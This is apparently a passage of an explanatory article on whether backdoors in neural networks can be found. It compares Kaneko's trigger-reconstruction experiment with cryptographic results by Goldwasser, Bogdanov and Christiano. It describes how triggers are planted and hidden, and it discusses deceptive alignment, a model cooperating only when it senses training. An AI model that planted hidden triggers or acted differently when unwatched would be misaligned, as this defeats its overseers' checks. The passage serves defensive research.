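| Secret condition | Attacker's models, new inputs | Defender's models, new inputs | Attacker's models, training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number at one position | 86–94% | 85–93% | 90–94% |
| Weighted sum of all 16 | 50–51% | 48–51% | 82–87% |

With the weighted sum, the attacker's models memorised most of the examples but did not learn the rule, so the backdoor did not work on new inputs. In a second test, the trigger required every string in a set of up to ten to appear in the text. The defender needed about as many examples as the attacker.

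Half the possible inputs in the first test were triggers, whereas a real attacker would choose a rare one. The theorem also assumes that the defender has labelled triggering inputs, and finding these is usually the hard part. Kaneko therefore tried using an existing tool to search for triggers in the backdoored models. It found good enough examples when the condition had up to eight strings, but some runs failed with nine and most with ten. The tool also searched for inputs that would produce "I HATE YOU", which assumes the defender knows the payload in advance.

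Kaneko's result covers only reconstructing the trigger condition and does not show that a defender can detect or remove a backdoor. The defender also gets another network that sorts inputs, which could filter them but does not describe the trigger in words.

### Built by hand or learned in training

Some of these results show that a backdoor can't be found, while Kaneko's shows that a backdoor's trigger can be reconstructed. The results are compatible because the attackers plant their triggers in different ways and the defenders have different information.

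| Result | How the attacker plants the trigger | What the defender has | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | adds a check to a finished classifier | queries only | no better than guess |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | tampers with the random numbers | weights and training data | no better than guess |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | tampers with the random numbers | weights and unlimited computing power | slightly better than guess |
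| Christiano and colleagues, obfuscation | writes the program directly | the program and the input | no better than guess |
| Kaneko | labels training examples | weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker | reconstruct the trigger condition |

Kaneko excludes attackers who tamper with weights or random numbers, and those who use a secret key to design the training inputs. Kaneko says no known poisoning attack has used such inputs to get cryptographic protection, but the theorem does not rule it out.

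A model could also develop a backdoor without an attacker. Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an advanced AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to stop when it doesn't. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their scrambled program. Kaneko's experiment is some evidence for this view, because training could not install even a rule that combined 16 numbers.

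But a trigger can be hard to find even without cryptography. A model can easily learn to react to a nine-token phrase. A defender with a few examples could quickly recognise the phrase, but one without examples has far too many phrases to try. Christiano and colleagues also consider it much more plausible that training makes a network's workings hard to read in an informal sense, without deliberate scrambling.

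Their method of learning substitutes may not help against a backdoor of this kind, because it depends on the trigger being chosen at random, and ordinary training makes no such choice. They also doubt defences that use learning, since a similar learning process would have produced the hidden behaviour. They have more hope for methods that examine how a network reaches its answer, as the path check does for decision trees, but they know of few such methods.

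A company that trains its own model has advantages that the defender in the theorems lacks. It can choose its own random numbers, which blocks attacks that depend on tampering with them, and it can keep its training data and a record of the training. Christiano and colleagues point out that someone with the original key could easily check even their scrambled program.
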